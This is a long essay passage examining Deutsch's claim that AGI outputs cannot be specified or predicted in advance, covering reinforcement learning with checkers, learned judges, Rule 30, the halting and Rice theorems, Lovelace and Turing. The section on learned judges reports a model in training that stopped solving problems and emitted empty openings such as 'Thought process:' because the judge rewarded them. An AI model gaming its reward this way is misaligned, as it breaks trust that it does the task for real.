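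The first of three replies is that fitting the data does not make something a good explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch invents a rival to the Greek myth about Demeter and her daughter Persephone. In his version, Persephone escaped from the underworld, and each spring she takes revenge by filling its caverns with cold air, which pushes the hot air up to the surface and causes summer. This contradicts the original myth but predicts the same seasons. A program that only compared hypotheses with observations would have to accept both. For dark matter, it would also have to accept "something invisible, with whatever properties produce the gravity that astronomers have measured".

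A new experiment can eliminate one version of a false theory but leaves countless others. If Greek sailors had found that Australia has summer during the Greek winter, they would have refuted the myth. But Deutsch points out that its defenders could have added that Demeter banishes the warmth around her to the southern hemisphere when she is sad. He argues that science is possible only because people reject most false theories as bad explanations, without testing them. The LessWrong reader's program would need to do this too, and nobody has written down a check for bad explanations.

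A defender of the program could make its check stricter by demanding exact predictions and preferring short hypotheses. Deutsch objects that "Demeter did it" is short and still a bad explanation, but the stricter check would reject it because it predicts no dates or temperatures. The check would also count against most patched-up theories, because each patch makes a theory longer. It would therefore come closer to selecting good explanations than Deutsch allows, but it could still accept a theory that predicts well without explaining anything. After a few magic shows, for example, anyone can predict that the woman sawn in half will come back unharmed, without knowing how the magician does the trick.

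The second reply is that blind search would never succeed. A page of 3,000 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space, can have about 10⁴²⁹⁴ different texts. Another reader in the thread compared the proposal to presenting at a conference a program that plays the board game Go by considering every possible sequence of moves. The original objector answered that search can learn from experience. He thought that chess grandmasters consider fewer bad moves than beginners because they remember similar positions. He also mentioned the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method can do better only by exploiting something about the problems it meets.

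In another reply to Deutsch, *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet* (KurzweilAI, October 2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel blamed weak hardware, scarce funding and the difficulty of getting many different AI components to work together, whereas Deutsch had blamed bad philosophy. If Goertzel was right, engineers could specify each component in the ordinary way, and general intelligence might come from the combination without anyone having specified it. But the combined system would still need some way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

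The third reply is that a judge of explanations may need the same ability that the programmers are trying to create. Deutsch says this about judges in the Turing test. A reader in the thread applied it to dark matter, arguing that a program that evolves better explanations needs some way to tell, at every stage, which candidates are closer to being right. The objector thought the program could use the data for this, but a half-finished theory may fit the data worse than a useless one. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, his predictions were not much better than those of the Earth-centred system. The great improvement came decades later, when Johannes Kepler replaced circles with ellipses.

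The judge does not have to be perfect, though. One reader imagined evolving programs that try to predict whether other programs will ever stop. No such predictor can always be right, but if one predicts that a program will never stop, and that program stops after a thousand steps, the breeder can select against the predictor. Perhaps a rough judge of explanations could improve a population of theories in the same way. How well this works depends on how rough the judge is and on whether the programs evolve to exploit its errors.

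### Programs that learn to guess

AI developers have made a great deal of progress on guessing. They start with a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its guesses are already much better than random ones. They then improve the model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic checker scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely.

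Suppose that 2 attempts out of 16 pass. The average score is 0.125, so each success is 0.875 above average and each failure is 0.125 below it. In a common version of the method, these differences determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds occasionally.

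Better guessing at each step greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to find a proof. In the example of a 30-step proof with 20 possible continuations at each step, a program that picks at random has about one chance in 10³⁹ of finding a particular proof. It needs about a billion attempts if it picks the right step half the time, and about 24 if it picks the right step nine times out of ten. Levin thought people must have this sort of efficient guessing, and here a program acquires it through training with a fixed check.

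*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes training a language model on problems in mathematics, programming and other fields using simple automatic checks. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. For programming problems, the checker could run the model's code on test cases. For mathematics, it compared the model's final answer with the known one, so the correct answers were specified by list.

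Deutsch's premise fails here in another way. The trainers had the answers to the practice problems but not to the problems people would later give the finished model. Similarly, a mathematics teacher marks exercises against the back of the book and hopes that some of her students will one day prove something new, but she does not need to know what they will prove in order to set the exercises. Whether training a model this way has led to new knowledge depends on the particular results AI systems have produced.

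### Programs that learn to judge

Many tasks have neither a known answer nor a formal check. For these, developers often use another language model as the judge. They may ask it to score answers against a list of criteria, or to say which of two answers is better. The judge's scores then replace the checker's 1s and 0s.

This can work well when experts have supplied the criteria. For *HealthBench*, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked 262 physicians to help write criteria for judging answers to medical questions, such as whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. A language model then decided which criteria each answer met, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The criteria specified good answers by a test, so the physicians did not have to write out every acceptable answer. But they had to know what a good answer should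 contain, and nobody can yet write such criteria for the correct explanation of dark matter.

Learned judges can also make mistakes that no person would make. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the correct answer to a question and asked whether another answer matched it. A reply containing only a colon, or only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", could fool many of them. The researchers had noticed the flaw when a model in training stopped solving problems and started producing empty openings like these, because the judge rewarded them. Training a new judge on examples of such replies removed nearly all the errors, but a model rewarded for passing a judge will tend to find other weaknesses. For this reason, DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned judges when they trained their model's reasoning.

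Judging new ideas is hard for people too. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model, and each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying it out. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who read only the proposals had rated the language model's ideas as more novel than the human ones. When reviewers saw the finished projects, the scores of the language model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The experts' first impressions were a poor guide to which ideas would work, and a learned judge trained to imitate them would have made the same mistakes.

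So learned judges partly close the gap by extending specification by test to things like good medical advice, which experts can recognise but for which nobody could write a formal check. They are least reliable for ideas that differ from everything the experts have judged before, which are the ones Deutsch cares about.

### What no test covers

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected this for about half a century, partly because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent. A judge trained on the opinions of geologists in 1930 would have given the idea a low score. The judge might still have done well by every measure available at the time, because it would have agreed with the experts.

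The geologists were wrong as well, so the example does not show that people have an infallible test that programs lack. But geologists changed their minds in the 1960s, when studies of the ocean floor showed that new crust forms along ridges and spreads outwards. They had to accept a new account of what moves continents before they could see the merit of the old idea. A judge that engineers fix in advance can't do this. Engineers could retrain it after the discovery, but then people would be doing the part that Deutsch regards as creative. Engineers could also build a judge that revises its own standards, but nobody has a way to check whether its revisions would be improvements.

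Deutsch's argument holds up in part, because for some tasks nobody can state in advance a test that would accept the right answer and reject the wrong ones. Explaining something in terms that nobody has thought of yet is probably one of these tasks. But such a test might still exist, since people have been surprised before by what they could formalise, and a program trained on other tests might be able to do the task anyway.

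There is also no test for whether a program has chosen the right task. Engineers could give it a rule for choosing, such as preferring problems that it solves about half the time, which are neither trivial nor hopeless. The rule might even lead the program to interesting problems. But someone would have chosen the rule, and a problem of the right difficulty may still not be worth anyone's time. Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays factoring 2⁶⁷ − 1. Anyone can check his answer by multiplying the factors, but he could not have calculated whether the problem was worth his time.

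## What can "unpredictable before running" mean?

Deutsch's critics say people already run programs whose outputs nobody can predict. Whether this answers him depends on who is predicting, what they know about the program, and how much time and computing power they have. A shopper can't predict the security code her bank card will generate for her next payment, but her bank can. People may mean at least six things when they call a program unpredictable: its output may be unforeseen, random, unpredictable to an outside observer, computationally irreducible, undecidable or conceptually new.

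### Unforeseen

An output is unforeseen if nobody worked it out before the program ran. Suppose someone enters 8,317 × 4,629 into a calculator, and nobody has ever multiplied these numbers. The calculator displays 38,499,393. Anyone who remembers long multiplication could have predicted this in a few minutes. If one person had done so, the output would not have been unforeseen, even though the calculator would have been the same.

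Most useful programs produce outputs their users didn't foresee, because people usually run a program to learn something they don't already know. Unpredictability in this sense doesn't distinguish a calculator from a physicist.

### Random

An output is random if the program and its input do not determine it. For example, a program might read a radiation detector and print "heads" if the detector clicks within the next second and "tails" otherwise. According to standard quantum theory, even someone with a complete description of the program and the detector could predict only the probability of each word.

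This unpredictability disappears if a programmer replaces the detector with a fixed pseudo-random routine. A very simple routine starts with 7. At each toss, it multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. It prints "heads" if the result is 8 or more and "tails" otherwise. The first five results are 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10, so the program prints tails, tails, heads, heads, heads. Anyone who knows the routine and its starting number can write out every toss in advance, and the tosses repeat after the sixteenth. Better routines take far longer to repeat but are just as predictable to someone who knows them. Deutsch accepts that an AGI would still be an AGI after such a replacement, so randomness can't be what makes it an AGI.

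Mathematicians also call a fixed string of symbols random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives the example of "01" repeated a thousand times, which is not random because a few words describe it completely. Most strings have no such description because there aren't enough short programs. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of any given length can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. By this definition, a short program without input can never print a long random string, however irregular its output looks.

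### Closed to an outside observer

Some programs are unpredictable only to people who can't see inside them. Cryptographers design functions to have this property. A bank card's chip holds a secret key, often 128 bits long, and combines it with the details of each payment to produce a code. The bank has the same key, so it can compute the same code. A thief who has recorded thousands of payments and their codes should still have no better way to find the next code than guessing.

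The thief could test every possible key against the recorded codes. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, so a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 11 trillion years. An unlimited computer could do it, so this unpredictability depends on the thief's resources. There might also be a much faster method that nobody has found. A proof that no fast method works against some functions of this kind would also prove that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, which mathematicians have been trying to prove for over fifty years.

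An observer who doesn't know what kind of program is running can't be sure of its next output from past inputs and outputs alone. Any finite record of them fits infinitely many programs, which can give different outputs for the next input. A box that has printed 0 for every input so far may contain a program that always prints 0, or one that prints 1 for a single input that nobody has tried. More computing power does not help the observer choose between them.

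Sometimes the predictor knows the program but not the exact input. For example, one rule replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average, so an error of one billionth makes a forecast worthless after about thirty steps. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, because they can't measure the atmosphere exactly. A predictor who has the exact starting number and rounds the way the program does will get every result right.

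### Computationally irreducible

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its result much faster than running it. The only obstacle to prediction is the amount of computation required, since the predictor knows everything about the program and its input. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s, and his favourite example is a system called Rule 30.

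Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, which means that it consists of cells that all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. The cells form a row, and each is black (1) or white (0). If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. This covers eight cases:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
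|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary, which gives the rule its name.

Start with one black cell and nothing but white cells on either side. The only groups of three that contain the black cell are 001, 010 and 100. Each of them produces a 1, so the next row is 111. To get the row after that, add white cells at both ends to make 0011100 and read off the overlapping groups of three: 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. They produce 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The same procedure gives the later rows:

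```
row 0         1
row 1        111
row 2       11001
row 3      1101111
row 4     110010001
row 5    11011110111
```

According to the values on MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, the centre column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The left of the picture has regular patterns, but the centre column looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) reported that he had run many statistical tests on the column and never found a significant departure from randomness. His company's software used Rule 30 for many years to generate random numbers.

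Finding the centre cell of row n by running the rule means working out about n² cells. Some other rules have shortcuts. Rule 158 differs from Rule 30 only in turning 111 into 1 instead of 0. Zwirn and Delahaye pointed out that one can write down any row of Rule 158 without computing the rows before it. Even rows are repetitions of 1110 with a 1 at the end, and odd rows are 111 followed by repetitions of 0011. Row 1,000 is therefore 500 copies of 1110 and a final 1.

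Wolfram gave another example. If white is 0 and black is 1, Rule 30 sets each new cell to the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2, where p is the left neighbour, q is the cell itself and r is the right neighbour. Removing the qr term gives Rule 150. In Rule 150, the cell next to the centre is black if the row's number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, counting the starting row as 1, and white otherwise. The number 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which ends in three zeros, so the cell in row 1,000 is black. Working this out takes about ten steps, instead of the million or so needed to run the rule to that row.

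Nobody has found a shortcut like these for Rule 30, but that does not prove that there isn't one. In 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column:

1. Does it ever start to repeat?
2. Are black and white cells equally common in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps?

The centre column of Rule 30 does not start to repeat in its first billion cells. This is weaker evidence that it never will than it sounds, because Wolfram found a similar rule, with four colours instead of two, whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps the same colour for at least a million. The mathematician Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30's pattern can both become periodic, but one still might.

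*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) ruled out the simplest possibility, that a column eventually settles on one colour. It proved that a column can stay white for good only if the row is entirely white or has infinitely many black cells to the left of the column. A pattern that starts from one black cell never has such a row. A column can't stay black for good either, because a black cell's new colour is always the opposite of its left neighbour's, so the column to the left would have to stay white for good. Condrey noted that an earlier theorem of Jen's already excluded permanently black columns, and that his own result does not answer Wolfram's first question. Nobody has ruled out the next case, a column that eventually alternates between black and white.

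For the second question, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones among the first billion. He also explained that the colours occur equally often if the starting row is chosen at random, but this does not settle whether they do in the pattern from a single black cell. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) still describes the randomness of the centre column as a central open question.

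Wolfram suspects that the answer to the third question is yes, but he still expects that someone could reduce the work below n² steps. A yes would still allow a method that finds the cell in row one million in a million steps instead of a trillion, which most people would call a shortcut.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple methods of computing Rule 30's centre column. A machine with a few internal states and no other memory could do the test for Rule 150 by reading the row number's binary digits from right to left. Any machine of this type that produced the whole centre column of Rule 30 would need at least 8,191 states. The paper dates from September 2026, as does Condrey's, and treats the prize questions as still unanswered.

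#### The time hierarchy theorem

Computer scientists have proved that other problems have no great shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem establishes that, for any given amount of time, computers can solve some problems within that time but not within substantially less. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² × (log n)² steps for an input of length n, but not in about n² steps.

A simple version of the proof shows the connection to prediction. Suppose someone wants to know whether a program P, given its own text as input, will output "yes" within n³ steps, where n is the number of symbols in that text. They can find out by running P for n³ steps. Now suppose that a faster program, Q, always gives the right answer, for any P, in about n² steps. A programmer could then write a program R that runs Q on its input and outputs the opposite of Q's answer. R takes only slightly longer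 than Q, so if R's text is long enough (the programmer can pad it with blank spaces), R will finish within n³ steps when given its own text. It will output "no" if Q's answer is that R outputs "yes", and "yes" otherwise. Q is wrong about R in both cases, so no such program exists.

So no general method can predict what programs do much faster than running them. Some programs still have shortcuts, as Rule 158 shows. The proof also doesn't apply to Rule 30, because the proof relies on a program that can run its own predictor and do the opposite. Nobody has shown that the pattern Rule 30 produces from a single black cell does anything like this.

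For any *single* output, there is also a fast program that just prints it. Someone who already knows the billionth cell of the centre column can store it and look it up. So irreducibility has to be about an endless series of outputs.

#### A formal definition

Wolfram's informal idea was that the only way to know a system's state after n steps is to go through all the earlier states. Zwirn and Delahaye found this too strict. A program might go through states that differ slightly from the real ones and then correct the last one. It would not have followed the same path exactly, but it wouldn't have found a real shortcut either. Their definition allows for this. It applies to any function f that turns whole numbers into whole numbers:

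- An enumerator is a program that reaches f(n) by computing f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on in order. T(n) is the number of steps that the fastest enumerator takes.
- A program approximates an enumerator if, on the way to f(n), it writes down a series of intermediate results that one fixed program can convert into f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. As n grows, the time for each conversion must become negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time that the enumerator spends on each value.
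- The function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n approximates an enumerator.

For example, if the fastest enumerator takes n² steps, it averages n steps per value, so converting an intermediate result must take far fewer than n steps.

Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no program can compute an irreducible function faster than its fastest enumerator by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the function must approximate an enumerator. Adding the conversions turns it into a real enumerator and takes hardly any extra time, so the original program can't have been much faster than the fastest enumerator.

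They left open whether any particular function meets the definition. Their candidates included Rule 30, the nth prime number and 2ⁿ in ordinary decimal notation. The last seems to be a mistake, because one can get from 2 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with nine squarings and five doublings, without computing most of the powers in between. A follow-up paper, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), mentions a finding that irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents the problem.

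Wolfram observed that the centre column is completely predictable in one sense, because anyone can run Rule 30 to find its values. Someone with a faster computer can announce a cell before a slower computer reaches it. This is prediction in the ordinary sense, as when forecasters predict tomorrow's weather with a simulation that finishes today. Irreducibility rules out predictions that need much less work than the process itself, but not predictions that come from doing the same work sooner.

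### Undecidable

A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. The best-known example is whether a program will eventually stop. This result, the halting theorem, grew out of Turing's work of 1936, and its proof resembles the one above without the time limit.

Suppose a program H could tell, for every program P, whether P eventually stops when its input is its own text. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on whatever text it gets, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D gets its own text as input, H predicts whether D will stop on that input, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program like H can exist.

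An observer who waits long enough will get the answer from an irreducible process, but waiting may not settle whether a program will ever stop. If the program stops, the observer finds out. If it has been running for a thousand years, it might still stop later.

Strictly speaking, this is only a problem for programs with unlimited memory. A computer with N bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ possible states. If a program without further input is still running after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever. Rule 30 also eventually repeats if it runs on a finite ring of cells instead of an endless row. But this doesn't help in practice, because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

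#### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Rice extended the halting theorem to properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no program can tell, for every program, whether that program has it.

For example, no program can always tell whether another program will ever print the number 7. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P stops, by giving it a new program that runs P without displaying anything and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when P stops, so predicting whether it prints 7 would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

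The same method works for other properties. If programs that never output anything lack a property, we choose a program B that has it and write a new program that silently runs P and then does whatever B does. The new program has the property only if P stops. If programs that never output anything have the property, we choose a B that lacks it, and the new program lacks the property only if P stops.

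Deutsch claims that nobody can prove what an AGI will never think. Rice's theorem implies that ordinary programs have a similar limit, in that no general method can identify every output a given program will never produce.

#### A search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742, Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler about sums of prime numbers. The conjecture now named after Goldbach is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For instance, 8 is 5 + 3 and 36 is 29 + 7.

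Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can look for an exception. It starts with 4 and tries every pair of smaller primes. If a pair adds up to 4, it goes on to 6, then 8, and so on. If no pair adds up to the number it is checking, it prints that number and stops. The program will run forever if the conjecture is true and stop if it is false. Anyone who could predict whether it stops would have solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for almost 280 years when The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* described it in 2021. By then, people had checked the even numbers past a million million million without finding an exception.

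The article also explained that if mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture from their axioms, it must be true. If it were false, some number would be an exception, and checking that number would disprove it.

A similar program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had produced with its model Claude. Two independent groups of specialists endorsed it the next day. If the proof is correct, the search will never stop, which no one could have learned by running the program, however fast it ran.

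#### Two limits of these theorems

Both theorems are about all programs at once, so they do not imply that any particular program is unpredictable. For the Goldbach program, either a trivial program that prints "stops" or one that prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, but we don't know which.

A related result about single programs depends on the choice of axioms. Zwirn and Delahaye mention that for every formal system there is a program that never stops, although nobody can prove this within the system. Otherwise, one could solve the halting problem by running any program while listing all the proofs in the system, until either the program stopped or a proof that it never stops appeared. (This assumes that the system proves only true statements.) But a different system, with stronger axioms, may contain the missing proof. Deutsch's claim that there is no way of proving what an AGI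 won't think is therefore incomplete unless he says which axioms the proof may use.

The other limit is that programmers can write programs that are easy to prove things about. For example, a program that prints 0, then keeps adding 2 and printing the result forever, will never print 7, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. The same short proof rules out every odd number, even though the program never stops. Proving that the program never prints 7 would be much harder if the programmer added a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and an instruction to print 7 if the search succeeds, because that would require proving the conjecture.

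A very simple program can print every possible text, starting with the shortest. Nobody can prove that it will never print a given text, because it will eventually print them all. If Deutsch's claim were only about what a program outputs, this program would satisfy it without any intelligence.

### Conceptually new

An output is conceptually new if it uses ideas that the predictor does not yet have. Suppose a program subtracts 5 from 3 and prints −2. Someone who knows only positive numbers may be able to predict every other subtraction she has seen the program do, but she would expect this one to have no answer. A schoolchild who has learned about negative numbers would predict −2. The program and its output are the same for both, so whether the output is conceptually new depends on what the predictor knows.

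It can also change with time, as with the AGI restored from an old backup, whose explanation of dark matter was no longer new to physicists. Popper's argument about predicting one's own future ideas concerns this kind of unpredictability.

Someone can predict a program's output without understanding it. For example, they can work out exactly when the program that prints every text will reach a certain page of physics without understanding the page. Something similar can happen with a proof. Alpöge's proof is code that software can check step by step. But according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

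More computing power helps the predictor only if she can use it to find the missing idea, for example by running a copy of the program on a faster machine and learning the idea early.

An output may also be only partly new. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not foreseen the proof, although one of them, Jonathan Keating, told Hindustan Times that it used many things people had already toyed with but had not put together.

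These kinds of unpredictability can occur separately. The result −2 is conceptually new to someone who has never heard of negative numbers, but a calculator computes it instantly. The trillionth row of Rule 30 may be impossible to find without enormous work, but we know in advance that it will be a row of black and white cells. Deutsch's dark-matter example requires outputs that are conceptually new, and a critic who points to a program with unforeseen or irreducible outputs has not shown that they are.

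### The six senses compared

| Sense | Does it belong to the program or the predictor? | Would more computing power remove it? | Does simulating the program count as predicting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | The predictor | Yes, and often pencil and paper are enough | Yes |
| Random | The program and its random source | No | No, because a second run may come out differently |
| Closed to an outside observer | The predictor, who lacks the key, the program or the exact input | Yes, if only the key is missing and the observer has enough recorded codes; otherwise no | Yes, but the observer lacks something needed to simulate it |
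| Computationally irreducible | The program, or more exactly the function it computes | No, although a faster computer gives each result sooner | Yes, and no other method is much faster |
| Undecidable | A whole family of programs | No | Only if the simulation stops or the event in question occurs |
| Conceptually new | Both, because it depends on the output and on the predictor's ideas | Only if it leads the predictor to the missing idea | It gives the output early, but the predictor learns the idea from the simulation |

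## Do ordinary programs already have unpredictable outputs?

Long before anyone had built a computer, people argued about whether one could produce anything its programmer had not put there. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. Freiberger's *Analysing Ada, continued* (2015) describes her plan for computing one of the Bernoulli numbers, an infinite sequence important in mathematics, from earlier numbers in the sequence. In the same note, Lovelace warned readers not to overestimate the engine. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She added that it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate a mathematical truth.

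Lovelace accepted that the engine's outputs could be unforeseen but denied that it originated them. She explained that nobody had to work out a formula before giving it to the engine, as long as they knew which operations it required. One of her examples was the Moon, whose path depends on the pull of both the Earth and the Sun. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe the resulting disturbances. They disagreed about whether 14 of these were positive or negative, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. The engine would have eliminated the errors of calculation, though not any errors in the observations. Lovelace also imagined giving the engine arbitrary formulas to produce results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, but she expected this to be little more than a philosophical amusement.

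### Turing's reply

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) discussed "Lady Lovelace's Objection" that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He agreed that the evidence available to her gave no reason to think it could. But the engine was universal, so if any digital computer could originate something, the engine could too, given enough speed and memory. In response to a variant of the objection, that machines can never do anything really new, Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by a teacher.

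Turing preferred a third version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, because he either did not calculate what they would do or calculated it carelessly. He expected critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and were no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. This is true but does not help his case much, because dice and earthquakes also surprise people.

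Turing also thought the objection relied on a false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that someone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A programmer may know every line of her program and still learn a great deal from its output.

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, noted that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and that people can surprise others without originating anything. In a 1951 BBC talk that Delacroix quotes, Turing required more than surprise, saying he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program made it do "something interesting which we had not anticipated". Requiring the result to be interesting excludes surprises caused by his own careless arithmetic, but he did not explain what makes a result interesting.

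Turing came closer to Lovelace's concern when he compared ideas to neutrons. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile it can grow until it destroys the pile. He thought that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

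### The Manchester program

Turing used another program to answer the argument that human beings can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. For example, a driver who stops at a red light and goes at a green one needs a further rule if both lights come on together. Turing agreed that people don't follow a complete set of rules. But he argued that laws of nature might still determine what they do, and that nobody could be sure they had searched long enough to rule such laws out.

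Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. At two seconds each, trying every number would take more than 500 million years. An investigator could try only about one number in 600,000 in the thousand years Turing allowed.

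The investigator might need only about twenty replies to identify the program. If each unit of storage held one binary digit, there were at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that size, and each reply would typically rule out all but one in 10¹⁶ of the wrong ones. But finding the right program could mean searching through about 10³⁰¹ candidates. An outside observer with limited computing power therefore could not have predicted the replies, although Turing, who knew the rules, could have worked out any of them by hand. The program shows that behaviour can follow simple laws and still look random, but Turing did not present it as a sign of intelligence.

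### Hash functions and random-number generators

A hash function does something similar using public rules. It turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. With SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Knowing one doesn't help anyone guess the other. The outputs are usually unforeseen, but a patient person could work them out with pencil and paper.

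Repeatedly applying a hash function may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method gets the result much faster than running every step. Websites often hash a password hundreds of thousands of times before storing the result, so that a thief who steals the file has to do the same for every password he tests. This slows the thief down only because nobody knows a much faster way to compute the result.

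Random-number generators vary in how unpredictable they are. A generator that reads a radiation detector is random in the strict sense. Many programming languages instead use the Mersenne Twister, a pseudo-random generator. Its output looks just as irregular, but someone who has seen 624 full outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones.

Whether a process has a shortcut can also depend on what the predictor knows. In 1999, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a number more than 600 digits long and challenged people to start with 2 and square it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the published number. He expected this to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot finished it in 2019, after about three and a half years of computing. Rivest had found the answer quickly because he knew the two prime numbers he had multiplied to make the long number.

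His method also works for small numbers. Suppose the number is 77, or 7 × 11, and someone wants the result after 1,000 squarings. This is the remainder when 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is divided by 77. By Euler's theorem, she can replace the exponent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 16, so she only has to divide 2¹⁶, or 65,536, by 77, which leaves 9. She needs the factors 7 and 11 to get the 60. Nobody knows how to factor a number as long as Rivest's in a reasonable time, so everyone else had to do the squarings.

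### Simulations

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that became famous in 1970. Each cell on an endless square grid is live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. One pattern of only five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Conway did not know whether any pattern could keep growing forever and offered $50 for the answer. Bill Gosper and his colleagues at MIT won the prize with a pattern that sends out a small moving shape every 30 steps.

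Conway wrote the rules himself and still did not foresee this output. Some questions about the Game of Life are also undecidable. People have built universal computers out of its patterns, so no program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether all its cells will eventually die.

It is less clear whether the game's outputs are conceptually new. The small moving shape is a glider, which returns to its original form every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Shapes and movement are not part of the rules. Someone could work out every cell correctly without noticing that anything had moved, and so predict the whole output without having the idea of a glider. In this case, Turing's imagined critic would be right, because people supplied the idea when they looked at the cells.

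### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM began work on a program to play checkers (draughts) in the early 1950s. The program started beating him quite early on, according to *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* in American Scientist. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of play.

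The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was possible. It scored each position it reached and assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position. The most important feature was the difference in pieces between the two sides, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel fixed this part himself because it helped to define the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to give its pieces away more effectively.

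He also supplied a list of 38 other features, such as how freely each side could move. He did not tell the program how important they were, or even which were good and which were bad. It used 16 at a time and worked out their weights from experience. Suppose it gave a position a score of 20 and then, after its own move and the opponent's reply, looked ahead and got 35. The first score was probably too low, so the features that had raised it should have had more weight.

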